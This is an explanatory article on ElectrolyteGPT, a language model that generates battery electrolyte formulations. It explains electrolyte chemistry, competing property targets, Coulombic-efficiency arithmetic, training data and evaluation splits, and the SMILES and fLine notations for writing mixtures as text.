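# ElectrolyteGPT: generating complete battery electrolyte formulations with a language model

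## What a battery electrolyte must do, and what ElectrolyteGPT does

ElectrolyteGPT is an artificial-intelligence model that generates recipes for battery electrolytes, the liquids that carry ions between a battery's two electrodes. A user sets target values for properties such as conductivity, and the model generates candidates, which can be new solvent molecules or complete formulations that specify the salts, solvents, concentrations and mixing ratios. Chibueze Amanchukwu's laboratory at the University of Chicago's Pritzker School of Molecular Engineering developed the model. First author Jaemin Kim, with Ke-Hsin Wang, Ritesh Kumar, Peiyuan Ma and Amanchukwu, published the work as *Generative Electrolyte Solvent and Formulation Discovery* in the journal JACS Au on 9 April 2026. The university announced it in late May, and news outlets covered it in June.

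Chemists had already used AI to pick out promising single ingredients, but ElectrolyteGPT generates the whole mixture. The results so far are modest. According to the University of Chicago's *"ElectrolyteGPT" can generate new formulations for battery development*, several of the compositions performed about as well as the best existing electrolytes in lithium metal batteries, but outperforming them remains a long-term goal.

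### What goes into the liquid

When a lithium battery discharges, lithium ions leave the negative electrode, cross the electrolyte and enter the positive electrode, while electrons travel through the external circuit and power the device. Charging reverses both flows. The electrolyte must keep conducting ions and blocking electrons while in contact with two very reactive electrode surfaces.

The salt supplies the ions. Lithium hexafluorophosphate, the usual salt in lithium-ion batteries, splits in solution into positive lithium ions and larger negative ions, but only because the solvent separates them. Solvent molecules are polar, so one part of each has a slight negative charge. These parts surround a lithium ion and pull it away from the negative ion, a process called solvation. The shell of solvent molecules then moves with the lithium ion.

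Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Electrolyte Evolution*, a review of electrolyte design, that the contents of the shell strongly influence the make-up of the solid electrolyte interphase (SEI). This thin film forms on the negative electrode from the debris of electrolyte that breaks down there. A good film lets lithium ions through and prevents further breakdown, while a poor one cracks and regrows, using up lithium and solvent each time.

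Li and colleagues describe a case in which the proportions of the solvents determined whether an electrolyte worked. Ethylene carbonate and propylene carbonate are solvents that differ by one small side group. Lithium moves in and out of a graphite electrode reversibly in ethylene carbonate, but propylene carbonate keeps decomposing. One mixture failed even though it contained more than 70% ethylene carbonate, because propylene carbonate still occupied over half the places around the lithium ions. Nobody could have predicted this failure from the ingredients alone, which is a good reason to want a model that handles ratios as well as molecules.

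Additives are minor components, usually included to improve the film. Vinylene carbonate has done this in commercial cells since the 1990s, according to *Revisiting Coulombic Efficiency Paradigm*. Fluoroethylene carbonate has a similar effect, but *Accelerating Electrolyte Discovery Using Generative Models and Molecular Dynamics Simulations* notes that it often makes the liquid thicker, which hurts performance when a battery has to charge or discharge fast.

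### Four properties that pull against each other

The Chicago team set targets for several properties, four of which the university names.

Ionic conductivity is a measure of how readily ions move through the electrolyte, given in millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm). Commercial lithium-ion electrolytes reach roughly 10 mS/cm at room temperature. Viscosity is the liquid's resistance to flow, given in millipascal-seconds (mPa·s). Water has a viscosity close to 1 mPa·s, and one of the sodium-battery electrolytes in *Nonflammable Ether and Phosphate-Based Liquid Electrolytes for Sodium-Ion Batteries* had a viscosity of about 4 mPa·s at 20 °C.

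Oxidative stability is the highest voltage, measured against lithium metal, that the electrolyte withstands before it breaks down at the positive electrode. Li and colleagues put the limit of conventional electrolytes based on ethylene carbonate at about 4.3 volts. Ordinary ethers, a family of solvents compatible with lithium metal, become unstable above 4 volts, according to *Electrolyte Engineering for High-Voltage Lithium Metal Batteries*. At the high end, *Fluorinated ether electrolyte with controlled solvation structure* reports 5.5 volts.

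Coulombic efficiency (CE) is the share of the charge put into a cell that comes back out in the same cycle. The values of interest all lie between 98% and 100%, where small differences determine whether a battery is useful.

Kumar and Amanchukwu had found such a list hard to satisfy in earlier work. "The champion molecule in one property is not the champion molecule in another," Amanchukwu told Dailing in *A Big Data approach for battery electrolytes*. The reasons are physical, and two account for much of the difficulty.

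Take the amount of salt first. For a very dilute solution, two standard relations from physical chemistry combine into a formula for the conductivity κ:

κ = n e² / (6π η r)

Here n is the number of charge carriers per unit volume, e the elementary charge, r the radius of the ion and η the viscosity. Adding salt raises n, which increases conductivity, but it also raises η, which slows every ion down. The first effect is larger at low concentrations and the second at high ones, so conductivity climbs to a peak and then falls as salt is added. In propylene carbonate the peak comes at about 0.7 moles of salt per litre, or one unit of salt to fifteen solvent molecules, as measured in *Anionic Effects on Lithium‐Ion Transport in Highly Concentrated Lithium Salt/Propylene Carbonate Solutions*. *Molecular Flexibility-Controlled Ion Solvation and Electrode Reaction Kinetics* reports a peak nearer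 1.0 moles per litre in a sulfite solvent.

The formula is only approximate at battery concentrations. *Ion Transport in (Localized) High Concentration Electrolytes for Li-Based Batteries* found that viscosity alone could not explain the differences in ion transport between electrolytes. So conductivity and viscosity are related targets, but a model cannot simply infer one from the other.

The best salt concentration for other properties is often well above the one at which conductivity peaks. In a dilute electrolyte, many solvent molecules are not bound to an ion, and this free solvent resists oxidation poorly. With enough salt, almost no solvent stays free. The negative ions then enter the shell around the lithium and break down into a tougher film. However, Li and colleagues note that the resulting liquid is expensive and viscous. One remedy is to thin it with a diluent that barely dissolves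 the salt, which keeps the concentrated clusters intact. This works, but it adds another ingredient and another ratio to get right.

The second conflict sits inside the solvent molecule. An ether oxidises when the positive electrode pulls electrons from it, and the electron-rich oxygen atom is a weak spot. Fluorine attracts electrons very strongly. Attach some to the molecule and it draws electron density away from the oxygen, so the ether survives a higher voltage. Unfortunately the same electrons hold the lithium ion, as *Recent advances in electrolyte molecular design for alkali metal batteries* explains, and with fewer of them the solvent grips lithium more weakly. More of the salt then stays in pairs or clusters, and conductivity tends to suffer. (Weak solvation has its uses, since it also lets negative ions into the shell, where they can help to build the film.)

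Chemists have found ways around this tendency. One solvent carries its fluorine in the middle of a lengthened chain, as far as possible from the oxygen atoms. Another approach is to use less fluorine. *A monofluoride ether-based electrolyte solution* describes an ether with a single fluorine on the end group, where comparable molecules have two or three. The single fluorine helps bind the lithium ion, and conductivity improves without a loss of oxidative stability. *Metal Battery Anode* gives a conductivity of about 8 mS/cm at 30 °C and a CE of 99.75% for one such ether, bis(2-fluoroethyl) ether. Before ElectrolyteGPT, Amanchukwu had worked on this problem with a family of molecules that joined a fluorinated segment to an ordinary ether segment. Both the ratio of fluorine to oxygen and the length of the ether chain changed the stability and the conductivity. Moving one atom can change the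 outcome, and a generative model might make such choices well, provided it has learned from enough good examples.

### Why Coulombic efficiency rules an anode-free cell

The Chicago team tested its electrolytes in anode-free cells, a demanding kind of battery. An ordinary lithium-ion cell stores lithium in graphite at the negative electrode. Graphite holds about 370 milliampere-hours per gram, compared with 3,860 for lithium metal, so a lithium metal battery replaces the graphite with lithium foil. An anode-free cell leaves out the foil too and starts with a bare current collector, usually copper. The first charge plates lithium from the positive electrode onto the collector, and discharging strips it off again.

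Sources disagree about how much energy density a cell gains from leaving out the lithium foil. Wondimkun, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond conventional lithium-ion*, list 400–480 watt-hours per kilogram for anode-free cells and 300–350 for cells with the foil. Menkin, Ayerbe and colleagues (2026), in *Anode‐Free Cell Concepts*, modelled complete cells and found that removing the foil brought almost no gain by weight, because lithium is very light compared with the copper. They did find a gain by volume, but the amount of material on the positive electrode mattered far more than the foil. Their estimate seems the safer guide because it counts parts that, they argue, the literature often overlooks.

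It is also an unforgiving one. Lithium disappears into the growing film, corrodes where it touches both copper and electrolyte, or breaks off as "dead" metal with no electrical connection to the collector. A cell with thick foil makes up such losses from its reserve and can look healthy until the reserve runs out. An anode-free cell has no reserve. If a fraction CE of the lithium survives each cycle, the capacity left after n cycles is roughly CE to the power n:

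| Average CE | Left after 100 cycles | Left after 500 cycles | Cycles until 80% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | under 1% | 22 |
| 99.8% | 82% | 37% | 111 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% | 223 |
| 99.96% | 96% | 82% | 557 |
| 99.98% | 98% | 90% | 1,115 |

Engineers commonly treat a battery as worn out when 80% of its capacity is left. An anode-free cell with an efficiency of 99% reaches that point after about three weeks of daily charging.

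The first cycle is usually less efficient than the rest because the film has to form from nothing. Wondimkun and colleagues give first-cycle efficiencies of about 85–95%, and 98–99% as typical of later cycling on plain copper. *Anode‐Free Sodium Metal Batteries*, a review of sodium cells, to which the same arithmetic applies, calculates the capacity left after n cycles as the first-cycle efficiency times CE to the power n − 1. To keep 80% of its capacity after 200 cycles, a cell needs an average CE of 99.89% in the later cycles if it loses nothing in the first, and 99.94% if it loses 10%. These calculations assume that CE stays constant and that the positive electrode loses nothing, so real cells can do worse.

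Menkin and colleagues say that long life requires an average Coulombic efficiency above 99.9%, which nobody has yet achieved over long-term cycling in anode-free cells. This requirement helps in judging the "long-term cycling" that Kim and colleagues report in their abstract, where the number of cycles and the capacity left at the end matter more than the phrase.

The capacity a cell keeps at a given CE also depends on the type of cell. Li and colleagues cite a diluted, highly concentrated electrolyte with a CE above 99.5% in a cell that kept more than 80% of its capacity after 700 cycles. An anode-free cell running at exactly 99.5% would keep about 3% after the same number of cycles. A high measured CE can also be misleading. Menkin and colleagues warn that soft shorts, which are tiny and often temporary lithium bridges between the electrodes, can make a failing cell look stable and even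 push its measured CE above 100%.

CE is therefore a difficult target for a model, because an error of even a tenth of a percentage point can matter. A cell with a CE of 99.9% lasts twice as long as one with a CE of 99.8%.

### The number of possible recipes

Suppose a chemist has 10 salts and 100 solvents and wants to try each salt in every pair of solvents. There are 4,950 pairs. With 5 salt concentrations and 9 mixing ratios for each pair, the total is 10 × 4,950 × 5 × 9, or about 2.2 million recipes. Testing them all at a hundred a day would take about 60 years. Including one of 20 additives at one of 3 doses raises the total to more than 130 million.

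All of those recipes use molecules that already exist. The University of Chicago gives the common estimate that 10^60 molecules could exist. This figure is also used in drug discovery, and it is best read as a rough guess at the number of possible small organic molecules. Most of them would be useless as battery solvents, but if only one in a trillion trillion were suitable, 10^36 would remain.

On 6 June, *Щоб винайти ідеальний акумулятор не вистачить життя, але вчені знайшли спосіб* ("A lifetime is not enough to invent the ideal battery, but scientists have found a way"; Рефагі, 2026) introduced ElectrolyteGPT to Ukrainian readers as a chatbot for analysing more data than there are stars in the observable universe. No such data exist. The number refers to molecules, most of which nobody has ever made, and the model learned from a far smaller collection.

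A computer could go through 2.2 million recipes one by one, but 10⁶⁰ molecules are too many to list. A generative model instead learns what plausible electrolytes look like and writes new ones, so it doesn't need a list.

### From data to battery

ElectrolyteGPT is a transformer, a type of neural network that processes a sequence of tokens by calculating how relevant each one is to the others. In a molecule written as text, a token may be the letter for an atom or the symbol for a bond. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers over many examples until it predicts missing or upcoming tokens well.

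*Improving Performance Prediction of Electrolyte Formulations with Transformer-based Molecular Representation Model* (2024) describes a separate electrolyte model that first learned to restore hidden tokens in about 618 million general molecules, then went through a second round of training for electrolytes. GPT-type models typically learn to predict the next token instead, so they can write a new sequence from beginning to end.

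Kim and colleagues first assembled a database of compounds relevant to electrolytes, because models trained on the usual collections tend to produce drug-like molecules. They then devised fLine, a notation that writes a whole mixture as a line of text, and had the model generate solvents and formulations to match chosen property values. Finally, they synthesised the generated solvents, mixed the formulations, checked them against the targets and cycled them in anode-free lithium metal cells.

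## Collecting data on electrolytes for the model to learn from

A generative model generates molecules that resemble its training data. The large public collections of molecules are mainly for drug discovery, and a model trained on them "will generate drug-like molecules," as Amanchukwu put it in the University of Chicago's announcement.

Drugs make poor electrolyte solvents. An electrolyte solvent has to be a thin liquid, but a typical drug molecule is fairly large and is solid at room temperature. Drugs also often carry hydroxyl groups (an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom), which help them dissolve in water and bind to proteins but react with lithium metal, releasing hydrogen gas. 1,2-dimethoxyethane, a standard ether in lithium metal research, is much smaller than a typical drug, with only four carbon atoms and two oxygen atoms.

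Kim, Wang and colleagues in Chicago therefore trained ElectrolyteGPT on a narrower, curated dataset, which their abstract calls an "electrolyte-relevant database". A model trained only on such compounds generates new ones that at least look like electrolyte solvents. Neither the abstract nor the university's announcement gives the size of the database, its sources or the number of measured values for each property. Amanchukwu speaks only of "limited data". The laboratory's earlier projects are the best guide to how it selects molecules and how few measurements exist for them.

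### Filtering 134 million molecules

Kumar, Wang and Amanchukwu (2026), in *Using electrolyte solvent embeddings to guide battery electrolyte discovery*, started from the same drug-oriented collections: eMolecules, with about 24 million molecules that chemists have made, and PubChem, with about 110 million. According to the paper's supplement, they removed every molecule with a feature known to be incompatible with lithium batteries, such as a hydroxyl group, a transition metal, or a double or triple bond between carbon atoms. This left about 175,000 molecules, or one in 770.

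Such a simple rule also excludes some useful compounds. The additive vinylene carbonate, for example, would fail because it has a carbon–carbon double bond. This matters little in a search for solvents, but a model meant to suggest additives would need a different filter.

Next, the team used three machine-learning models to predict the conductivity, oxidative stability and Coulombic efficiency (CE) of each remaining molecule. For oxidative stability, they entered only the molecule's structure. Conductivity and CE are properties of a solution, so the team also had to choose a salt, a concentration and a temperature. They chose LiFSA, a common lithium metal salt, at 25 °C, with a concentration of 1 mole per litre for conductivity and 2 moles per litre for CE. The CE model also needed a current density and a test protocol.

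The team then filtered the pool by eScore, a rating that combines the three predictions, which left 59,851 molecules. According to the supplement, this step removed the compounds with non-zero eScores. Since the rating is meant to pick out good molecules, the team may have meant the compounds that scored zero.

Only 3,880 of the 59,851 candidates were for sale. The team picked 15 to test, favouring those that cost no more than about $300 and would arrive within six weeks. One of them, a fluorine-free ether, reached a Coulombic efficiency of nearly 99%.

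In *Unlocking the Chemical Space for Rechargeable Batteries*, Zhang, Mercado and colleagues (2026) built a battery-specific set of 115,756 molecules to train a different generator. ElectrolyteGPT may not have learned from this set, but the set's size is probably typical of the field. A model can learn from such a set what a plausible solvent looks like, but to learn how a solvent performs it also needs labels, meaning property values attached to the examples, which are much harder to obtain.

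### Electrolytomics and the eScore

The three predictors came from Electrolytomics, a project that Kumar, Vu and colleagues published in Chemistry of Materials in April 2025. The laboratory had been collecting the project's data since 2020 from about 250 papers, which span more than 50 years of research and cover thousands of potential electrolytes.

Most of the data collection was manual. Battery researchers tend to publish their measurements as points on a graph, which a program that reads only text misses. "Even the models today really struggle with extracting data from images," Amanchukwu told Dailing in 2025. Since then, *ElectroChemLLM* (2026) has presented a pipeline that uses a language model to extract electrochemical records from the literature and standardize their format.

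For conductivity and oxidative stability, the Chicago team screened molecules with Chemprop, a neural network that treats a molecule as a graph of atoms joined by bonds. For CE they used partial least squares regression, which compresses the input features into a few combinations that track the property and fits a straight-line relationship to them. This much simpler method suits small datasets, which a large network can memorise without learning anything general.

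The eScore turns the three predictions into one number so the team can look for molecules that do well on all three. To compute it, the team runs each predictor on a molecule under fixed conditions and combines the outputs, using a notebook in the *Electrolytomics* code repository. The method of combining them matters: a plain average would let excellent conductivity mask a CE low enough to ruin the battery. Because every input is a prediction, errors in any of the three models affect the score, including those of the CE model, which had the least training data.

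The preprint of *Electrolytomics* (2024) stated that its conductivity models "outperform" molecular dynamics, a method that simulates the movement of every atom in a liquid. The version published a year later made the weaker claim that the models "yield results similar to" such simulations. The models are still useful because a trained model makes a prediction in a fraction of a second, while a simulation can take days.

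The team also tested its predictions in the laboratory. It reports that an electrolyte found through the screening had a conductivity above 1 mS/cm, was stable up to 6 volts and supported efficient cycling in an anode-free cell. The voltage is impressive, but the conductivity threshold is only a tenth of what commercial electrolytes reach.

The predictors did well on molecules chemically similar to those in the training data and poorly on dissimilar ones. This is the project's most important result for a laboratory that wants to discover new solvents.

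### Thousands of conductivities, 150 efficiencies

Conductivity data are relatively easy to collect. A chemist fills a small cell with liquid, applies an alternating voltage and gets a value within minutes. Warming the same sample by ten degrees gives another value. One published collection, gathered from the lithium-ion literature, has conductivity measurements for 13,666 formulations. Another, *CALiSol-23* (de Blasio, Elsborg and colleagues, 2024), covers many salts, solvents, concentrations and temperatures.

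A large dataset can still cover a narrow range of chemistry, however. If a laboratory measures one solvent and one salt at five concentrations and ten temperatures, it adds fifty data points but only two substances. In an extreme case, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), which presents a family of general chemistry models, draws on 888,045 observations of density and related properties of mixtures, but these involve just 715 molecules.

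Coulombic efficiency takes far longer to measure, because somebody has to build a cell and cycle it. At a current of 0.5 milliamperes per square centimetre, plating a typical test amount of lithium (1 milliampere-hour per square centimetre) takes two hours, and stripping it takes two more. A hundred cycles take about 17 days. Shorter protocols of around ten cycles still take several days, and a careful laboratory repeats the test in two or three cells. If no company sells the solvent, a chemist has to make it first.

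The best-known early dataset comes from *Data-driven electrolyte design for lithium metal anodes* (Kim, Oyakhire and colleagues, 2023), by a Stanford team unrelated to the Chicago one. It contains 150 Coulombic efficiency (CE) values from the literature and the team's own experiments. The electrolytes used 54 solvents and 17 salts, and their efficiencies ranged from 80% to 99.5%.

The Stanford team did not train its models on CE directly. Good electrolytes crowd together just below 100%, so the team converted each value to a logarithmic one:

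LCE = −log₁₀(1 − CE)

A CE of 90% becomes 1, 99% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3. Halving the lithium lost per cycle adds 0.3, whether the electrolyte was poor or excellent.

With so few examples, the team kept the inputs simple too. They described each electrolyte by 13 ratios of its chemical elements and found that a linear model with four of them worked best:

LCE = 2.112 − 4.481 sO − 13.460 aC + 0.188 InOr + 0.052 FO

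Here sO is the oxygen ratio of the solvent, aC the carbon ratio of the negative ion, InOr the ratio of inorganic to organic elements and FO the ratio of fluorine to oxygen. Solvent oxygen mattered most, and electrolytes with less of it tended to have a higher CE. The team used this design rule, drawn from 150 data points, to find electrolytes with fluorine-free solvents and measured a CE of up to 99.70%, higher than any in the dataset.

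The model's predictions weren't precise. On held-out data it had a mean squared error of 0.34 in LCE, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.59. For an electrolyte whose true CE is 99%, an error of that size gives a prediction of either 96.1% or 99.7%. An anode-free cell would fall to 80% of its capacity after 6 cycles at the lower CE and after 86 at the higher one. Three more elaborate algorithms had almost the same error, which suggests that the data and the crude inputs limited the model's accuracy. Element ratios can't distinguish two molecules with the same atoms arranged differently, even if the two perform differently.

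*Open Electrolyte Databank*, a 2026 proposal for a shared public resource, describes a CE dataset about ten times as large as earlier public ones. If the comparison is to the Stanford set, the new dataset has roughly 1,500 entries, still a small fraction of the data available for conductivity.

### Filling the gaps with simulations

A team that has too few measurements can calculate values instead. The chemistry models mentioned above were trained on conductivity values that a physical model of electrolytes produced for 24,822 mixtures, each with one salt and three solvents. *Differentiable OPLS Force Field Parameterization for Ionic Electrolytes* (2026) describes a database of 10,000 formulations, made from 67 solvents and 15 salts, with simulated values for conductivity, viscosity and other properties.

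Simulated data are consistent and can cover any number of recipes, but the values depend on the assumptions of the theory used to calculate them. The database of 10,000 formulations lists two conductivities for each recipe, one from the Nernst–Einstein method, which treats ions as moving independently, and one from the Onsager method, which accounts for ions moving together. A positive and a negative ion that drift as a pair carry no net charge, so the Nernst–Einstein figure is usually too high in concentrated electrolytes. A model trained on that figure will overestimate conductivity for the same electrolytes.

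*Integrating Molecular Dynamics and Machine Learning for Solvation‐Guided Electrolyte Optimization* used simulations to design 11 electrolytes for lithium metal batteries, on the assumption that every salt would mix fully with every solvent. Four of the electrolytes froze or separated into layers when mixed.

Simulation helps least with CE, the property with the least data. CE depends on how a film forms, cracks and regrows over many cycles, which Kim, Oyakhire and colleagues considered too computationally demanding to simulate. Simpler calculations are poor substitutes. Kumar, Wang and Amanchukwu calculated how strongly each of their 15 solvents binds a lithium ion, but binding strength did not explain which solvents dissolved the salt or which gave a high CE.

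A compromise is to simulate the inputs and measure the outputs. *Physics‐Guided Descriptors Enable Data‐Efficient Prediction of Battery Coulombic Efficiency* describes a model trained on small experimental datasets, with the solvent's arrangement around the lithium ion as a key input. The model accounted for about 91% of the variation in CE in its test set, and it predicted a higher CE when the solvent played a smaller role around the ion. This agrees with what chemists already believed about negative ions and film formation, which makes the result easier to trust.

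Another approach is to train one model on many properties at once, so that plentiful data on some properties can improve predictions of those with little data. *ElectrolyteFM* (2026) reports that this halved the error in predicting measured conductivity compared with the best earlier method and cut the error for viscosity by 27%. The benchmark behind those figures covers twelve properties, but only four have measured values, and CE isn't one of those four.

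### Different tests and missing failures

Two laboratories can measure different Coulombic efficiencies for the same electrolyte, because the result also depends on the current, the amount of lithium plated in each cycle, the temperature and the construction of the cell. Kumar, Wang and Amanchukwu found that one solvent caused soft shorts in cells with a single plastic separator, but not in cells with a layer of glass fibre between two separators. If a table listed both results under only the electrolyte's name, a model trained on it would see identical inputs with different outputs.

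Oxidative stability has a similar problem. Researchers usually raise the voltage slowly and watch for a rise in current, but they disagree about how much current counts as breakdown. A lower current threshold gives a lower stability voltage for the same liquid.

The Stanford team dealt with this by accepting only cells that had run at 0.4 to 1 milliampere per square centimetre and plated 0.5 to 1 milliampere-hour per square centimetre. The Chicago team made the conditions inputs to its CE model, which allows it to use more data but requires the model to learn the effect of each condition from a limited number of examples. The Chicago approach should be better with enough data, since it can in principle correct for the test conditions, but the Stanford approach seems safer with only 150 points. Both approaches require a record of how each value was measured, so *Open Electrolyte Databank*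 proposes to link every composition to its test protocol.

Chemists rarely publish their failures. One who finds that a solvent destroys lithium metal will usually move on to another solvent. The lowest CE in the Stanford dataset is 80%, which is already useless in a battery, but real failures are often much worse. Kumar, Wang and Amanchukwu did document theirs. One solvent dissolved only 0.04 moles of salt per litre. Another gave efficiencies below 70% in all three cells. After 17 hours in a third solvent, a piece of lithium foil had formed bumps and the liquid had turned yellow.

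Such results are valuable because they show the limits of what works. A generator trained only on published successes has no examples of molecules that look right but fail. Some failures are also hard to record. A solvent that doesn't dissolve the salt has no CE, so its entry in the table is blank, just like the entry for an experiment nobody has tried.

### Testing a model on unfamiliar chemistry

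To measure how well a model predicts, researchers hide part of the data during training and test the model on it afterwards. They usually choose the hidden part at random, but with electrolyte data this can be badly misleading.

Suppose a dataset has the conductivity of one recipe at 20, 25 and 30 °C. A random split may put the 20 and 30 °C values in the training set and the 25 °C value in the test set. The model can then get the answer right by interpolating between two near-duplicates, and its score will be a poor measure of how it would handle a new solvent.

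A stricter split keeps all measurements of a recipe together, in either the training set or the test set. An even stricter one holds out every recipe that contains a certain solvent, or a whole chemical family, for example by training on carbonates and testing on ethers. The test error normally grows with each step. The error on an unseen family is the most relevant to discovery, because design rules for one family often fail in another, as Kumar, Wang and Amanchukwu point out for ethers and carbonates.

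Sorting molecules into families requires some measure of similarity. A common choice is the Tanimoto coefficient, which the Chicago team calculates from "fingerprints", lists of 2,048 ones and zeros that record which small fragments a molecule contains:

TC = N_common / (N_common + N_different)

N_common is the number of fragments that two molecules share, and N_different is the number that only one of them has. The score ranges from 0 for fingerprints with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. It is useful but imperfect, because molecules that share many fragments can still behave differently in a battery.

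The Stanford study shows how much the choice of test can matter. The model's typical error was 0.59 on the held-out data but only 0.17 on 13 other electrolytes it had not seen. For a true CE of 99%, an error of 0.17 means a prediction between 98.5% and 99.3%. But the 13 were new combinations of well-known solvents and salts, such as ethylene carbonate and lithium hexafluorophosphate, and the same team measured them all, which removed differences between laboratories. The result is good evidence that the model can rank new combinations of familiar ingredients, but it is only weak evidence of how well the model handles new molecules.

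Amanchukwu told Dailing, "I don't want to find a molecule that was already in my training data," and his group tested its predictors on molecules left out of training. Accuracy dropped, but this result is a better guide to how well the predictors would work on new molecules than a good score on a random split would have been.

Even when the test solvents are kept out of the training data, the CE data gives only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. The Electrolytomics data on CE covered only 53 solvents, so holding out a fifth of them leaves about 11 to test on, and one or two unusual molecules can change the result. Those solvents are also a biased sample. Kumar, Wang and Amanchukwu counted 2,500 open-chain ethers, with or without fluorine, that have up to six carbon and oxygen atoms, and researchers had tried 23 of them in lithium metal batteries.

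Long life in an anode-free cell requires an average CE above 99.9%, but the best electrolyte in the Stanford dataset had 99.5%. A model trained on similar data and given a target of 99.9% would have to extrapolate beyond every training example, even if it used only solvents from those examples.

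## Writing a whole mixture as one line of text

ElectrolyteGPT works with text, so the Chicago team had to turn each electrolyte in its database into a line of characters. SMILES, a notation chemists use for single molecules, has no place for amounts, so the team extended it into fLine, a notation for whole mixtures.

### SMILES and what it leaves out

SMILES represents each atom with one or two letters, and atoms next to each other in the text usually share a bond. It leaves out most hydrogen atoms because software can work out where they belong. Three examples show most of the other rules.

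Sodium chloride is written `[Na+].[Cl-]`. The square brackets enclose charged atoms, and the dot means no bond connects the parts on either side.

Ethylene carbonate is written `C1COC(=O)O1`. The two 1s mark atoms that bond to each other to close a ring. The equals sign marks a double bond, and the parentheses hold a side branch, here an oxygen atom outside the ring. Adding a C at the front gives `CC1COC(=O)O1`, propylene carbonate, the close relative that keeps decomposing on graphite.

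LiFSI, a salt the Chicago team calls LiFSA, is written as `[Li+].FS(=O)(=O)[N-]S(=O)(=O)F`. The negative ion follows the lithium ion and the dot. It has a charged nitrogen atom between two sulfur atoms, each of which is also bonded to two oxygens and a fluorine.

Most molecules have several valid spellings. `O=C1OCCO1` is also ethylene carbonate, written from a different starting atom. Software can convert all of a molecule's spellings to a single "canonical" one, so that a database doesn't list the same solvent twice.

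A chemist could list the contents of an electrolyte in plain SMILES by joining them with dots. Lithium hexafluorophosphate (LiPF6) in ethylene carbonate and ethyl methyl carbonate, a common lithium-ion recipe, would be:

`[Li+].F[P-](F)(F)(F)(F)F.C1COC(=O)O1.CCOC(=O)OC`

But this line is the same whether the electrolyte contains a little salt or a lot, and whether it is at −20 °C or 60 °C. Repeating a molecule could show its share, but a ratio of 34 to 66 would take 17 copies of one solvent and 33 of the other. The same dot also separates the ions within the salt and separates the salt from the solvents. A notation for mixtures needs a second separator, or software can't tell which part of the line an amount belongs to.

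### The fields of fLine

According to the University of Chicago, fLine describes the structures of the components, the solvent ratio, the salt concentration and the temperature. Neither the university's announcement nor the abstract by Kim and colleagues gives the separators, the order of the fields, the units or the way numbers become tokens. The following line is an illustration of the idea, not real fLine:

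`[Li+].F[P-](F)(F)(F)(F)F : 1.0 M ; C1COC(=O)O1 : 0.34 ; CCOC(=O)OC : 0.66 ; 25 C`

The amounts of salt and solvent are written differently because chemists usually prepare an electrolyte by mixing the solvents in a chosen ratio, then dissolving enough salt to reach a chosen number of moles per litre.

The notation needs a temperature field as well as the ingredients because conductivity depends on temperature. Without that field, one liquid measured at ten temperatures would produce ten identical lines with ten different conductivities. The field is also needed to compare the model's recipes fairly, since reaching 10 mS/cm at 60 °C is much less impressive than reaching it at 25 °C.

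The university adds that the team could adapt fLine to include current density and capacity if needed, which implies that the current version omits them. Yet Coulombic efficiency (CE) depends on both, and the laboratory's earlier CE predictor took test conditions as inputs. The team may have left them out because many published records lack these details, or it may have restricted the data to similar tests.

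### One recipe in several units

The example above is a standard recipe, 1 M LiPF6 (1 mole per litre of solution) in ethylene carbonate and ethyl methyl carbonate at 3:7 by weight. The solvent ratio in the line is 0.34 to 0.66 because it is by number of molecules, not by weight.

A mole of ethylene carbonate weighs 88.1 grams and a mole of ethyl methyl carbonate 104.1 grams. In 100 grams of the solvent mixture, the two amounts are therefore:

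30 / 88.1 = 0.341 moles of ethylene carbonate

70 / 104.1 = 0.672 moles of ethyl methyl carbonate

Ethylene carbonate makes up 0.341 of 1.013 moles, or 34%. Mistaking 3:7 for a mole ratio would make this 30%, and mistaking it for a volume ratio would make it about 40%, because ethylene carbonate is the denser liquid. All three mixtures are plausible electrolytes, so neither mistake would look wrong in the data.

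The salt is harder to convert because molarity refers to the volume of the finished solution, which changes as salt dissolves. *A Unified Predictive and Generative Solution for Liquid Electrolyte Formulation* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule of thumb that a solution of x M needs about x(1 + 0.05x) moles of salt per litre of solvent, or 1.05 moles for 1 M. A litre of the solvent mixture contains about 11 moles of molecules, so the recipe comes to 8.7% salt, 30.7% ethylene carbonate and 60.6% ethyl methyl carbonate by mole. Reading "1" as one mole percent would give about a ninth of the intended salt.

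Some chemists give moles of salt per kilogram of solvent instead. For this recipe the two figures are close, because a litre of the solvent weighs not much more than a kilogram. But fluorinated solvents can be much denser. In one with a density of 1.5 grams per millilitre, one mole of salt per kilogram of solvent is about 1.4 M by the same rule of thumb.

Even "per kilogram" can mean per kilogram of solvent or per kilogram of the whole electrolyte. *Interaction of High Flash Point Electrolytes and PE-Based Separators for Li-Ion Batteries* lists an electrolyte with 0.787 moles of LiPF6 per kilogram, which includes the salt, according to a footnote. Per kilogram of solvent, the figure is 0.89. A program that extracted the table without the footnote and took the kilogram to be solvent would record 12% too little salt.

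Combining data from different papers requires converting all of this to one unit, and some of the conversions are guesses. Yang and colleagues needed densities to convert volume ratios. When a paper didn't give them, they looked them up or used a model's predictions. They also assumed that a mixture's volume equals the sum of its liquids' volumes. They acknowledge that these steps may introduce errors. A ratio such as "0.34 : 0.66" may therefore be less precise than it looks, because the second decimal may depend on an estimated density.

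### Turning numbers into tokens

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, so its designers also have to decide how to split numbers into tokens. There are several common ways to do this.

The simplest way to write an amount is to give each character its own token, so 0.34 becomes "0", ".", "3" and "4". Ten digits and a decimal point can then express any amount. But ordinary training treats digits as symbols with no built-in size. If the right answer is 0.34, predicting 0.94 is penalised no more than predicting 0.24, although 0.94 gives a far worse recipe. The model has to learn from examples which digits are larger. SMILES also uses digits, but as labels for closing rings. The 1s in `C1COC(=O)O1` don't represent a quantity, so separate tokens for amounts would help.

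Another option is to give each possible ratio its own token. Yang and colleagues used steps of 5% when they estimated the number of possible recipes. Steps of that size would need only 21 tokens, but a 2% additive would round down to zero. Steps of 0.1% would keep the additive but need about a thousand tokens, many of which would rarely appear in a small dataset.

A designer can also feed numbers directly to the network instead of writing them as text. This preserves their magnitude and works well for a model that predicts properties, but a model that generates formulations would need an extra component to output amounts.

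With any of these methods, a generator can write ratios that don't sum to 1. If it gives one solvent 0.34 and the other 0.70, software can rescale both or set the last one to the remainder. Either repair changes the model's recipe, so an evaluation should test the repaired version.

### Twenty-four lines for one liquid

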